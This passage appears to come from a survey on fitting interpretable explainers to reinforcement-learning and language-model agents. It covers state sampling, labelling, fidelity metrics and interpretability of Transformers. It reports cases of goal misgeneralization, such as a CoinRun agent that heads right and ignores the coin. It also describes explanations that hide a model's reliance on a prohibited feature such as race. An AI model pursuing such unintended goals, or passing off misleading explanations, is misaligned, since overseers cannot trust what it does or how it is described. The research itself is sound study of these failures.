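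The agent did worst when segments were already filled or the player had been moved. In those games, it mostly stood still and often finished without covering a single segment. Those games were still playable. An agent trained from the beginning with random starting positions scored 90% of what the original agent scored in the normal game, and one trained with filled segments scored 77%. The comparison agent for games with fewer enemies scored only 14%, so results for that edit are harder to interpret. The original agent also consistently overestimated how much reward it would collect from off-policy and unreachable states, whereas in normal play its errors were small and about equally likely to be too high or too low.

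Witty and colleagues didn't fit an explainer, but their results suggest that one trained only on the normal game would have few examples, if any, of the agent standing still for long periods. It would probably output a normal move in the states where the agent freezes. The agent's value estimates wouldn't reveal the error, because they were too high in those states. The activity of the network's last layer was a more promising signal. In the states where the agent did worst, this activity differed most from what it had been during training.

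This 2018 result covers one game and one family of agents, so it doesn't show how brittle current agents are. The study also suggests a partial remedy in how the agent is trained. An agent that began every training episode with 50 random actions collected almost twice as much reward as the standard agent from human starts and in all the edited games. Two agents that play the normal game well can therefore behave very differently outside it, and on-policy labels alone may not be enough to tell which kind an explainer is describing.

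### Exploring for even coverage

An exploration policy tries to visit as many different states as possible instead of succeeding at the task. One common objective is the entropy of the state distribution,

$$H(d)=-\sum_s d(s)\log_2 d(s),$$

which is highest when every state is equally common. The Four Rooms robot's route has an entropy of 4 bits, and an even spread over the 103 cells other than the goal has 6.7.

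*Building surrogate models using trajectories of agents trained by Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares this kind of sampler with others in four simulated tasks. CartPole (balancing a pole) has four state variables and Mountain Car has two. HalfCheetah and Ant, both simulated walking robots, have many more. The surrogates again model the environment rather than an agent, predicting the next state from the current state and action. They are scored by $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones. Each figure below is an average over test sets from all the samplers, so surrogates that predict well across many kinds of states score higher.

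| Source of the training states | CartPole | Mountain Car | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert agent | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Random actions | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Expert and random together | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Entropy-seeking agent | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| All three together | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| States drawn at random | 0.97 | 1.00 | below −1 | below −1 |

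The expert scored low in CartPole because a good balancer hardly moves the pole, so its data cover even less of the state space than random play does. In Ant, the random agent stayed near the start and the expert ran in one direction, which left a large area that neither visited. Combining the two agents' data didn't help in either robot task, but adding the entropy-seeking agent's data did.

It is unclear how far this applies to explainers, since an agent's choices may be easier or harder to predict than a robot's movements. But the comparison suggests that two narrow samplers can miss the same states, so a researcher should check which states a mixture covers before assuming it is broad. Sampling states evenly also has a drawback when the explainer must stay small. In Four Rooms, only about 16% of the labels in an even sample would be for states on the robot's actual route.

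A compromise is to explore first and then hand over to the agent. *Explore-Go* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2024) does this when training agents. A separate policy explores for a random number of steps, up to a fixed limit, and the agent then acts from the state reached. The paper illustrates the method with a cross-shaped grid and four tasks, each with its own background colour. The colour predicts the correct move perfectly along the shortest paths, but not across all reachable states. Agents trained with the exploration phase coped with new colours, unlike agents trained without it. If a researcher used the same procedure for an explainer, every label would still record the agent's own choice, but from a much wider range of states.

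One way to look for varied states without running the agent again is to record them during its training, which includes the period when it still made mistakes. Engelhardt and colleagues (2023) did this and labelled the states with the finished agent's actions, but they report that it was not successful.

### Logged data

Sometimes there is no simulator, only a log from a system already in use. The log contains real conditions that a simulator may leave out, but it may no longer match deployment if the building, the customers or the agent have changed since it was recorded. It may also mix several decision-makers, such as an older version of the agent and a human who took over in difficult moments. Those difficult states are worth having, but the log records the human's actions there instead of the agent's.

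Logs can be as unbalanced as rollouts. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Imbalanced Datasets* (2023) studies training agents from stored data, using mazes in which few recorded runs reach the target, so states near the target are rare. It suggests that sampling such data uniformly gives the agent too little training on the rare successful runs, but warns that resampling also changes the distribution. An agent that is still interacting with its environment can correct for this by collecting new experience, which is impossible with a fixed log.

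### Selecting critical states from a larger pool

Whatever the source of the states, a researcher doesn't have to train on them in proportion to their frequency. *ORCAID* groups similar states into clusters and picks among the cluster centres uniformly, so a thousand near-copies count about as much as a handful. It then adds a little random noise to each chosen centre and queries the agent for its action there. *AgentCPM-Report* sampled the rarer and harder actions more often and the easy ones less often, though it did so to train an agent, not to explain one.

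Bastani and colleagues select by how much a mistake would cost. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy, and let $V(s)$ be the reward it can expect if it follows its policy from the start. Before fitting each tree, they resample the states with probability proportional to

$$V(s)-\min_a Q(s,a),$$

the gap between the agent's policy and the worst available action. Suppose a car on an empty road can expect 10 points if it drives well and 9.5 if it makes the worst move, whereas beside a cliff the figures are 10 and −90. The weights are 0.5 and 100, so the fitting program sees each cliff state 200 times as often. For agents that output only action probabilities, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of each probability as its $Q$ value.

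This is a sensible use of a small tree's limited space, but it can't select a cliff state that nobody recorded. It also relies on value estimates that may be poor outside the agent's usual states, as they were in Amidar. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* instead groups states according to how the agent's policy moves between them, then identifies the important states from those groups.

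Some researchers deliberately sample failures. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) uses a search program to find episodes in which an agent fails, combines them with an equal number of ordinary episodes, and fits decision trees to predict which ones are faulty. The trees were highly accurate on this balanced data, but their warnings would be right less often in deployment if failures are rarer there. Suppose a rule flags 95% of faulty episodes and 5% of ordinary ones. On balanced data, 95% of the episodes it flags are faulty. If only 1% of real episodes are faulty, that falls to 16%. The rule can still describe well how the agent fails, but estimating how often its warnings will be right requires weighting the two groups by their real frequencies.

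## Labelling the states with the agent's outputs

Once the states are chosen, the researcher must decide which of the agent's outputs to record as labels. The label can be the action the agent picks, such as "left". If the agent's network computes a probability or an estimated reward for each action before the agent picks one, either set of values can be the label instead.

### Actions, probabilities and values

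The chosen action is the easiest label to get, since it requires only watching the agent, and it is usually all that a log contains. Farooq and Iqbal used it for their drones, fitting trees that disagree with as few recorded actions as possible. But the label doesn't show how close a decision was. A state in which the drone barely prefers "left" gets the same label as one in which going right would cause a crash. Qian and colleagues couldn't fit a logistic regression to the Ms. Pac-Man agent's actions because they were all the same, although the probabilities behind them may still have varied from state to state.

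Action probabilities let the explainer learn how strongly the agent prefers each action. The researcher can read them from the agent's output layer, as *Distillation Strategies for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) does, or estimate them by sampling the agent's action repeatedly in the same state. Counting exact matches no longer works as a score. For a yes-or-no output, *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) instead averages the squared difference between the agent's probability and the explainer's over a stated distribution of inputs. If the agent's probability is 0.7 and the explainer's is 0.6, the squared difference for that input is 0.01.

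Estimated values show how much worse each alternative action would be. Using them requires an agent that computes them, such as a deep Q-network, and access to them. Bastani and colleagues used them to decide which states to weight most heavily. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (2025) trains a linear explainer on advantages, which measure how much better an action is than the agent's average behaviour in that state.

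Values are hard to copy directly. Suppose an agent values "left" at 10.00, "right" at 9.98 and "stay" at 9.50. An explainer that estimates 9.98, 9.99 and 9.50 has a tiny squared error but picks the wrong action. One solution is to turn the values $q_a$ into probabilities with a softmax,

$$p_a=\frac{e^{q_a/\tau}}{\sum_b e^{q_b/\tau}},$$

where a lower temperature $\tau$ exaggerates the differences. At $\tau=1$, the three actions get 39%, 38% and 23%. At $\tau=0.01$, they get 88%, 12% and practically zero.

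*Policy Distillation* (Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2015) compared the three kinds of label by training new networks to copy deep Q-networks in four Atari games. The table gives each copy's score as a percentage of the original agent's, in games started from positions that human experts had reached.

| Label | Breakout | Freeway | Pong | Q*bert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values | 33.9 | 99.4 | 94.4 | 122.2 |
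| Best action only | 77.6 | 101.4 | 94.9 | 147.6 |
| Softmax of the values, $\tau=0.01$ | 94.7 | 103.5 | 100.9 | 155.0 |

Sharpened probabilities did best in every game, and researchers still use them, for example in *Practical Policy Distillation for Reinforcement Learning in Radio Access Networks* (2025). But the table only compares scores, not how closely a copy imitates its agent, and a copy that earns 155% of its agent's score is evidently behaving differently. Sharpened probabilities also don't show how often the agent takes each action. A deep Q-network normally takes the action with the highest value every time, so a label of 12% for "right" doesn't mean that it goes right 12% of the time. Users of an explainer trained on such labels need to know that it describes the agent's relative preferences among actions.

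### Agents that act at random

Many agents draw their actions at random. Suppose an agent goes left 70% of the time in some state and right otherwise. An explainer that always gives the same answer does best by answering "left", which matches 70% of single recorded draws. Two independent draws from the agent agree only 58% of the time, since $0.7^2+0.3^2=0.58$. In general, if the agent takes action $a$ with probability $p(a)$, the best fixed answer matches a draw with probability $\max_a p(a)$, which is never smaller than $\sum_a p(a)^2$, the probability that two draws agree.

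This makes exact-match fidelity misleading. An explainer that had learned the 70/30 split exactly and sampled its answers from it would match 58% of recorded actions. An explainer that always answers "left" would match 70%, even though it misses the agent's randomness. Scoring the explainers' probabilities instead corrects the ranking, because the squared error for "left" is zero for the first explainer and $(1-0.7)^2=0.09$ for the second.

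Estimating the probabilities accurately takes many queries per state. In this state, 20 queries leave a standard error of about 10 percentage points, and reducing it to 2 takes about 525. An alternative that needs fewer queries is to query many states once each and average the labels within each leaf of the tree. But if half the labels in a leaf are "left", the agent may go left with probability one half in every state there, or it may always go left in half of the states and always right in the rest. Distinguishing these cases requires repeated queries in the same state.

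With language-model agents, the agreement also depends on how much of the output counts as the label. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity was 0.87 for the sequences of tools the models used and 0.69 for the arguments they gave those tools. Their final written answers matched word for word less than 5% of the time. An explainer is therefore more likely to match the label if it only has to predict the next tool than if it must also predict the arguments, such as search terms. But these figures understate how consistent the agents are in any one state, because two runs are in different states once they have diverged.

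The wording of the state also changes the label. Ezaki and colleagues took 48 situations from their simulated circle of agents and showed each to a GPT model 32 times in each of three descriptions. The action probabilities differed between descriptions by an average total variation distance of 0.344, compared with 0.092 between repeated measurements of the same description. Even two histograms with the same numbers under different labels produced action probabilities that differed by 0.290. A researcher who reformats the states before querying the agent may therefore collect labels that don't match how the agent acts on the states in their original format.

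### Correcting for the agent's disagreement with itself

Niu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Staged Semantic Distillation*, built a surrogate for 200 language-model agents that trade ten stock indices in a simulated market. Each day, an agent looks up news and indicators and writes an analysis. In each of five daily rounds, it writes a rationale and then buys or sells. One 102-day run took 203,100 model calls and sampled each decision only once. The surrogate is a small neural network, so a person can't read it as they could a decision tree, but scoring it raises the same problem.

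To find out how often the agents would repeat their own decisions, the researchers returned them to 1,998 recorded first-round situations and asked for the decision 20 more times in each. They scored by balanced accuracy, the average of the match rate on recorded buys and the match rate on recorded sells. Let $p(a\mid x)$ be the agent's probability of action $a$ in situation $x$, $\pi_a$ the share of all decisions that are $a$, and $f(x)$ the surrogate's choice. Then

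$$S=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_x\Bigl[\sum_a \frac{p(a\mid x)^2}{\pi_a}\Bigr],\qquad A=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_x\Bigl[\frac{p(f(x)\mid x)}{\pi_{f(x)}}\Bigr],\qquad R=\frac{A}{S}.$$

$S$ is the agent's agreement with itself, $A$ is the surrogate's agreement with the agent, and $R$ is the ratio. Dividing by $\pi_a$ gives buys and sells equal weight, even when one is more common than the other.

The researchers did this under two conditions. In one, they gave both the agent and the surrogate the agent's recorded analysis. In the other, each had to produce a new analysis before deciding.

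| | Recorded analysis | New analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's agreement with itself ($S$) | 93.7% | 78.6% |
| Surrogate's agreement with the agent ($A$) | 91.0% | 72.5% |
| Ratio ($R$) | 97.1% | 92.3% |
| Ratio for a constant guess | 53.4% | 63.6% |
| Estimated agreement of the best fixed predictor | 94.8% | 83.0% |

The ratio $R$ can exceed 100%. If an agent goes left 70% of the time in half of its states and right 70% of the time in the other half, $S$ is 0.58, but an explainer that always picks the more likely action has an $A$ of 0.70 and an $R$ of 121%. Niu and colleagues therefore present $R$ as a diagnostic and don't claim that the surrogate is equivalent to the agent.

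The best fixed predictor, which always picks the action the agent is more likely to take, seems a more useful comparison. The surrogate falls 27 points short of perfect agreement with a new analysis. No fixed predictor could avoid about 17 of those points, and the other 10 are the surrogate's own errors. The ratio of 92.3% makes that gap look smaller than it is, partly because even a constant guess gets 63.6%.

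The correction took 119,880 extra model calls, more than half as many as the original run, and covers only the first round of each day. The surrogate's 77.8% balanced accuracy over whole trading days therefore has no corrected version.

The two conditions also show that most of the randomness comes from the agent's analysis, since the agents repeat their decisions about 94% of the time once the analysis is fixed. Someone who has read the analysis could therefore predict a decision fairly well, though it may look random from the news and prices alone.

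### When the explainer sees less than the agent

Suppose the robot in the four rooms alternates between two errands and remembers which one comes next. At cell (3,3), it goes right on one errand and up on the other. An explainer whose only input is the cell gets both labels for the same input, and if the errands are equally common, it can match at most half of them. The labels look like those of a robot that acts at random. Restoring the robot's memory from one visit and querying it repeatedly would distinguish the two, because this robot would give the same answer every time.

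*Benchmarking and Enhancing Skill-Level Memory for Partially Observable Robotic Manipulation* (2026) defines tasks of this kind as ones in which two histories lead to nearly identical observations but call for different best actions. For an explainer, the relevant difference is in the actions the agent actually takes, good or bad. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, which fits trees using only observed states and actions. In a simulated rescue, an engineer heads east from one corner of the map. It may be exploring every room before it clears any rubble, or clearing rubble as soon as it finds some. Its position and current move are the same in both cases, but its next move differs.

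A fitting program will use any available input that reduces the apparent noise, even one the agent ignores. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) gives the example of a dashboard light whose state depends on what the driver has just done. The light helps predict the driver's next action, so a model that relies on it can have a low error even on held-out data, although the driver isn't responding to the light.

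The agent's own previous action is often the most tempting stand-in. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) shows why with a game that has five levers, one of which is correct for the whole episode. The expert knows which lever it is, but the learner sees only the past pulls and some unreliable feedback on each. If the expert pulls the correct lever 90% of the time and the feedback is wrong 40% of the time, a single pull of lever 3 by the expert multiplies the odds that lever 3 is correct, relative to any other lever, by 36, while negative feedback reduces them by only a third.

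That inference is correct while the expert is pulling the levers. When the learner takes over, its first pull is a guess, but it treats the guess as the expert's choice and keeps repeating it. In the settings where this went wrong, the learner found the correct lever in only one episode in five, even after 2,000 pulls. An explainer that never takes control could apply the same rule to the agent's logs and score very well, but it would be wrong about the reason, since the agent's last pull of lever 3 isn't what causes it to pull lever 3 again.

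A better remedy is to give the explainer a small memory. *Explainable Representation of Finite-Memory Policies for POMDPs using Decision Trees* (2024) represents a policy as memory nodes combined with decision trees. In node $n$ with observation $z$, the action is $\gamma(n,z)$, and a second function $\delta$ gives the next node. The errand robot needs two nodes, one per errand. If the memory is inside a neural network, someone has to extract the nodes first. *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2018) does this by adding elements to the network that can take only a limited number of values.

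### Inventing a history

If an agent has no memory, its output in a state doesn't depend on how the state came about. *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that such an agent's outputs are available as labels for any distribution of states. An agent with memory also needs a history to produce its output. When a state comes from a rollout, the researcher can save the agent's memory along with it. A state drawn at random or made by editing the map has no history, so the researcher must invent one.

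*Reinforcement learning with world model* (2019) lists four ways to initialize an agent's memory partway through an episode during training: leave it blank, replay the whole episode, restore a saved memory, or first run the agent through some of the preceding steps. Only the blank memory works without data recorded earlier in the episode, and the resulting label describes what the agent would do if the episode had begun at that point.

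Suppose a researcher moves the doorway at (6,3) to (6,4) and wants the errand robot's label for the cell beside it. A memory copied from the normal map could contain a doorway that is no longer there. Another policy could instead steer the robot to the cell while the robot's memory updates. That history would match the new map, but the robot might never have chosen those moves. Either choice could affect the label, so it makes sense to try several histories and mark the label as uncertain if the robot's outputs differ.

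A language-model agent's history is text, and who wrote it can affect the agent's output. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) had five chat models read answers that they and the other models had written to the same 20 prompts. Every model was more certain of the next word when the text was its own. Across model families, the entropy of a model's output was three to four times lower on its own text, though the effect was essentially absent in the smallest models. These were chat answers, not decisions by agents, and greater uncertainty about words may not change which action an agent picks. Still, a history written by a researcher or another model could make an agent look more random than it is in use. Letting the agent write as much of its own history as possible reduces that risk.

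### Labels that go out of date

A label records the agent's output at the time of the query, and further training can quickly change that output. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) found in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* that, in a typical Atari run, a single update to a deep Q-network's weights changed its preferred action in about 10% of states. When they asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates such a change would take, the median answer was 1,000.

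The agent's preferred actions keep changing after it has stopped improving. Late in training on Pong, when the score was no longer changing, each update still altered the preferred action in about 5% of states. An explainer that matched the old network perfectly would have a fidelity of about 95% after one more update, on the states used for that measurement. A steady score is therefore no evidence that old labels are still correct. The drop in fidelity doesn't simply add up over many updates, since later changes can reverse earlier ones. Changes were less common when Schaul and colleagues used a training method that widens the gap between the best action's value and the rest, which suggests that labels go out of date first in states where the top actions have similar values.

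The old states remain usable, so the researcher can freeze the new version of the agent and query it in them. Saved memories complicate this because the old network produced them. *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning* studies this "recurrent state staleness" in training. For labelling, it is safest to run the recorded history through the new network so that it builds its own memory.

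If the agent runs on a company's servers, it can change without the researcher knowing. Niu and colleagues used a model whose provider doesn't identify versions. They recorded the market run on November 6, 2026, queried the agents again on November 10, and repeated 128 of the situations on November 14. The agents' agreement with the recorded decisions had changed by −0.36 points with the recorded analysis and +0.26 points with a new one, both within the noise. Four stable days are weak evidence about the following months. But with 20 draws per situation, the check needs only about 7,700 model calls, so a researcher could repeat it for as long as the explainer is in use.

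## How missing states make an accurate explanation wrong

An explainer can reproduce every label for the wrong reason, even if all the labels are correct and up to date. Lakkaraju and colleagues give a minimal example with two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$. The agent outputs 1 if $x_2$ is zero or more and 0 otherwise, while the explainer applies the same check to $x_1$. The two features are perfectly correlated in the sample, so the outputs always agree there and fidelity is 100%, although the explainer ignores the only feature the agent uses.

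To see how quickly fidelity falls when the correlation weakens, suppose both features follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is $r$. Then

$$x_2=r\,x_1+\sqrt{1-r^2}\;z,$$

where $z$ is another such variable, independent of $x_1$. The point $(x_1,z)$ is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The explainer's output switches at the line $x_1=0$ and the agent's at the line $x_2=0$, and these lines cross at an angle of $\arccos r$. The outputs differ only in the two opposite wedges between the lines, which take up a share $\arccos(r)/\pi$ of all directions. Fidelity is therefore

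$$F(r)=1-\frac{\arccos r}{\pi}=\frac12+\frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}.$$

This gives 1.00 at $r=1$, about 0.86 at $r=0.9$ and 0.50 at $r=0$, where the explainer does no better than chance. The value falls fastest near $r=1$, dropping 4.5 percentage points as the correlation goes from 1 to 0.99. If the relationship reverses, so that $r=-1$, the explainer is always wrong.

The agent's rule is the same in all of these cases, and so is its label for any pair of values. A larger sample from the original distribution wouldn't help, because even a million more states with $r=1$ would include none in which the two features have different signs.

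Lakkaraju and colleagues point out that an explainer with perfect fidelity may respond quite differently from the agent when a single feature changes. This matters because people often use explanations to predict what would happen if one thing were different. Lakkaraju and colleagues propose training the explainer against shifted versions of the data.

This kind of substitution can mislead people. *How do I fool you?* (2019) considers a model that uses a prohibited feature, such as race, and explanations that mention only correlated features, such as zip code. In its study of experts in law and criminal justice, these high-fidelity explanations could lead participants to trust an untrustworthy model. Six of the experts were instead able to explore various explanations of the model, and only one of them trusted it. Six people are too few to establish much, but seeing several explanations that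 fit equally well is a sensible safeguard against believing the first.

### Rules that agree on every sampled state

If two explainers give the same output in every sampled state, any metric based on those states and their labels will score them equally. The fitting program then selects one by other criteria, such as rule length or the order of features in the data file. These criteria may be unrelated to how the agent decides.

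In the four-room example, a second tree could differ from the three-line tree only in columns 10 and 11, where it always outputs "right". Both trees match all 16 labels from the robot's route, so those labels give no reason to prefer either. Over the 103 cells other than the goal, the three-line tree matches the robot in 38 and the second tree in 34.

The route also contains no example of the robot going left or down, so a tree fitted to it will never output those moves. The robot goes left or down in at least 40 of the 103 cells. A tree fitted to the route's 16 labels can therefore match the robot in at most 63 cells, or 61%.

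Disagreement between explainers can at least show that something is wrong. In any state where explainers $e_1$ and $e_2$ give different outputs, at most one of them matches the agent. Under any distribution $D$,

$$F_D(e_1,\pi)+F_D(e_2,\pi)\le 2-\Pr_{s\sim D}[e_1(s)\ne e_2(s)].$$

If two explainers both score perfectly on the sample but disagree in 30% of deployment states, at least one of them has a fidelity of 85% or less in deployment. Calculating this limit requires no new labels, but it doesn't show which explainer is worse, and two explainers that agree may both be wrong.

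A sample often contains a few states where the rules give different actions. But if those states make up only 0.2% of the sample, the wrong rule still has a fidelity of 99.8%, and a program designed to keep the tree small may leave out the branch that would correct the error.

### An agent that goes right

Agents trained by reinforcement learning can themselves learn the wrong one of two rules that match during training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and must avoid monsters and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. The researchers trained an agent on 100,000 generated levels, all with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. When they tested it on levels with the coin in a random accessible place, it usually ignored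 the coin and went skilfully to the end of the level.

In the training levels, "goes to the coin" and "goes right" describe the same behaviour. Someone who knew how the agent earned its reward would probably prefer the first description, but an explainer fitted to those levels could have near-perfect fidelity with either one. The agent could also have learned either rule from those levels. The explainer may learn a different one from the agent, because the two models are trained by different methods, which may make different rules easier to learn.

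In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. The agent collected the coin in 59.13% of them, while a simple program that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down and to the right collected it in 55.50%. The agent's success rate is therefore weak evidence that it was aiming for the coin. Armstrong and colleagues think its small advantage may come from avoiding monsters, obstacles and dead ends. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin was in view behind it.

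Langosco and colleagues found a hint that the coin had some influence on their agent, since it missed the coin less often than they estimated a policy that ignored the coin would. "Goes right" is also only an approximation, because in one of Armstrong and colleagues' levels the agent stayed stuck on the left and did not go near the monsters.

The 59% figure also shows why an average over shifted levels can make the wrong explanation look better than it is. While the coin is still ahead of the agent, both rules will often have it move right. The rules clearly conflict once the agent has passed the coin, so a researcher would need to measure fidelity separately in those states.

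A third rule, "goes to the wall", also fits the training levels. To test it, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall in 114 test runs and went through it every time, which rules out the wall as its destination. However, this type of agent has a second output, the critic, which estimates future reward and guides the agent's training. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall and did not discernibly depend on whether a coin was visible. An explainer trained on the critic's values could therefore output "goes to the wall", while one trained on the agent's actions could output "goes right".

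### How much variety separates the rules

Small changes to the training levels had large effects on the agent. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random positions in 2% of training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it in the test levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original result, then spread the coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level. The agent trained on those levels also found coins in the rest of the level.

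These experiments changed the agent. Adding levels with randomly placed coins to an explainer's sample instead shows which rule the agent already follows. A few such levels may suffice to rule out "goes to the coin", provided the fitting program gives them enough weight.

The 2% result from CoinRun is not a general rule about how many unusual states are enough, because some agents need much more variety. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese in a maze. When the cheese was always in the upper-right corner during training, the agent learned to go to that corner, and it still went there when the cheese was somewhere else. When they trained it with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner, the agent still relied on location unless the region was quite large.

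Two rules can also be hard to separate when they are only loosely related. In another maze task, an agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. A tree fitted to the training mazes could correctly predict "go to the nearest key", and its reader could still wrongly conclude that the agent collects only as many keys as it needs.

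The substitute feature can be one that nobody had noticed. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes an agent for the video game Pong whose decisions people can read directly. The agent seemed to position its paddle according to the height of the opponent's paddle and largely ignore the ball. The researchers then discovered that the game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball's height with a small delay. In ordinary games, the explanation "follows the ball" would therefore fit the agent's behavior well, even though the agent seemed to be following the opponent's paddle.

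To separate the two, the researchers made the opponent stand still after returning the ball, and performance dropped. Maps of which objects mattered to two standard types of agent hadn't made this reliance on the opponent clear, because they marked both paddles and the ball as relevant. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) later found the same reliance in a network that received the positions and speeds as numbers. Some of its agents had a perfect average score of 21, so winning every point in the normal game doesn't show that an agent tracks the ball.

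### Looking inside the agent for clues

If two rules give the same labels in every familiar state, the agent's internal activity in those states might still show which rule it follows. This is the most serious objection to the view that a narrow sample reveals nothing about unfamiliar states. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on 270 small Transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. The networks are not agents, but their task contains the same ambiguity. Each network reads a string of up to 40 round brackets and accepts or rejects it.

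Let $o(j)$ and $c(j)$ be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first $j$ symbols of a string of length $n$. Two rules fit the training data:

- The counting rule accepts a string if $o(n)=c(n)$.
- The nesting rule also requires $o(j)\ge c(j)$ for every $j$, so that no bracket closes before its partner has opened.

Half of the training strings, such as `(())`, satisfied both rules, and half satisfied neither. All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of these two kinds. The next test used 1,000 strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in an invalid order, such as `))((`. The counting rule accepts these strings and the nesting rule rejects them.

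Sixty-six of the networks accepted every string, as the counting rule requires. Twenty-eight rejected at least 90% of the strings, though only three rejected them all. Another 18 accepted a string if its first symbol was an opening bracket, a rule the researchers hadn't built into the data. The remaining 158 fell in between. The number of layers had a large effect, but networks that differed only in their random starting weights or the order of their training data could also behave very differently.

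A researcher who listed every rule that fits the sample and then tested each one would have missed the rule that the 18 networks used on new strings, which was to go by the first symbol. That rule wrongly accepts half of the familiar strings that the network should reject, so the networks can't have been relying on it for those strings. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early training and that the networks learned to suppress it only on familiar inputs.

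Li and colleagues tried to predict the split from attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the input contributes at a given step. A Transformer computes several sets of these weights, each in a component called a head. The researchers looked for heads that separated the positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from the other positions. A head qualified if it did this in at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both kinds of position. They expected networks with such a head to follow the nesting rule, because the rule requires keeping track of these positions.

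That was usually right. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a qualifying head rejected more than half of the new strings. But only 68% of the networks that rejected more than half had such a head, so the test missed the rest.

Li and colleagues also checked how well the test ranked networks they had set aside. They measured this as the probability that a randomly chosen network from the nesting group ranks above a randomly chosen one from outside it, so a score of 0.5 would mean ranking no better than chance.

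| Information used to predict the rule | Random selection of networks set aside | Whole training setting set aside |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a qualifying head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Network size and training settings only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When the networks were selected at random, their training settings predicted the rule better than anything inside them. But the settings were almost useless for networks trained in a way the predictor hadn't seen. The attention patterns still helped with those networks, though less than before. Distribution shift can therefore also make a predictor based on a network's internals less accurate.

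The results were similar for 79 larger networks that turned English statements into questions. In the training sentences, the first auxiliary verb was always the main one, so the networks could learn to move either the first auxiliary or the main one to the front. For "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", the first rule produces "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" and the second produces the correct question, "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?" A head that attended to the main auxiliary in familiar sentences predicted which rule a network would use, with a ranking score of 0.76.

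A head can qualify without being part of the mechanism behind the rule. When the researchers disabled the attention patterns in the bracket networks, accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6% on average, but behaviour on the new strings often changed substantially. Some networks even followed the nesting rule more closely without patterns that correlated with it. Those patterns came from heads classified by their activity on the new strings. For heads classified on familiar strings, as in the prediction test, disabling attention tended to make networks follow the rule less closely. In the question-forming networks, disabling the relevant heads made almost no difference. The patterns can therefore be useful indicators of a behaviour even when their role in producing it is unclear.

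This evidence answers part of the objection to narrow samples. Familiar inputs can provide information about unfamiliar behaviour, but an explainer can't get it from labels alone, because the networks labelled familiar strings almost identically. Using that information requires access to the agent's internals and a good idea of which rules to look for. Li and colleagues could also check their predictions on hundreds of networks, which a researcher explaining one deployed agent usually can't do. Li and colleagues warn that similar analysis may be harder in larger models.

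*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) offers a second way to use internals. The method starts with a mechanism that a language model uses to answer familiar questions correctly, then checks whether that mechanism still works on an unfamiliar question. In one task, the model must say whether an item's price lies between two limits, and the unfamiliar questions include some with prices in lira instead of dollars.

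Their strongest method finds the part of the model's activity that carries a key intermediate result, then copies it from the unfamiliar question into the model's processing of several familiar ones. If the output then matches the model's answer to the unfamiliar question, the mechanism is probably intact and the answer is probably correct. Across five tasks, this improved the average score for predicting whether an answer is correct by 13.84% over earlier methods.

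This method needs the unfamiliar question, but not its correct answer. It can indicate that a model is in a situation where its usual mechanism no longer works, but it can't predict from familiar inputs alone what the model will do there. It predicts only whether an answer is correct, so for an explainer it would be most useful as a signal of when to stop relying on the explanation.

### Simplified models that fail in both directions

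An explainer can also fail on unfamiliar inputs when it is built directly from the network it describes. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small Transformers on strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep. The networks had to predict which bracket closes next, so they needed to find the most recent one still open. The researchers then simplified only one attention head.

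A head decides where to attend by comparing lists of numbers, called vectors, for different positions in the string. Friedman and colleagues simplified this in three ways:

- They kept only the few directions in which the vectors varied most.
- They grouped the vectors into clusters and replaced each one with the centre of its cluster.
- They gave all the attention to the single best match instead of spreading it over several positions.

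The first two methods used vectors from 1,000 training strings. The third needs no data.

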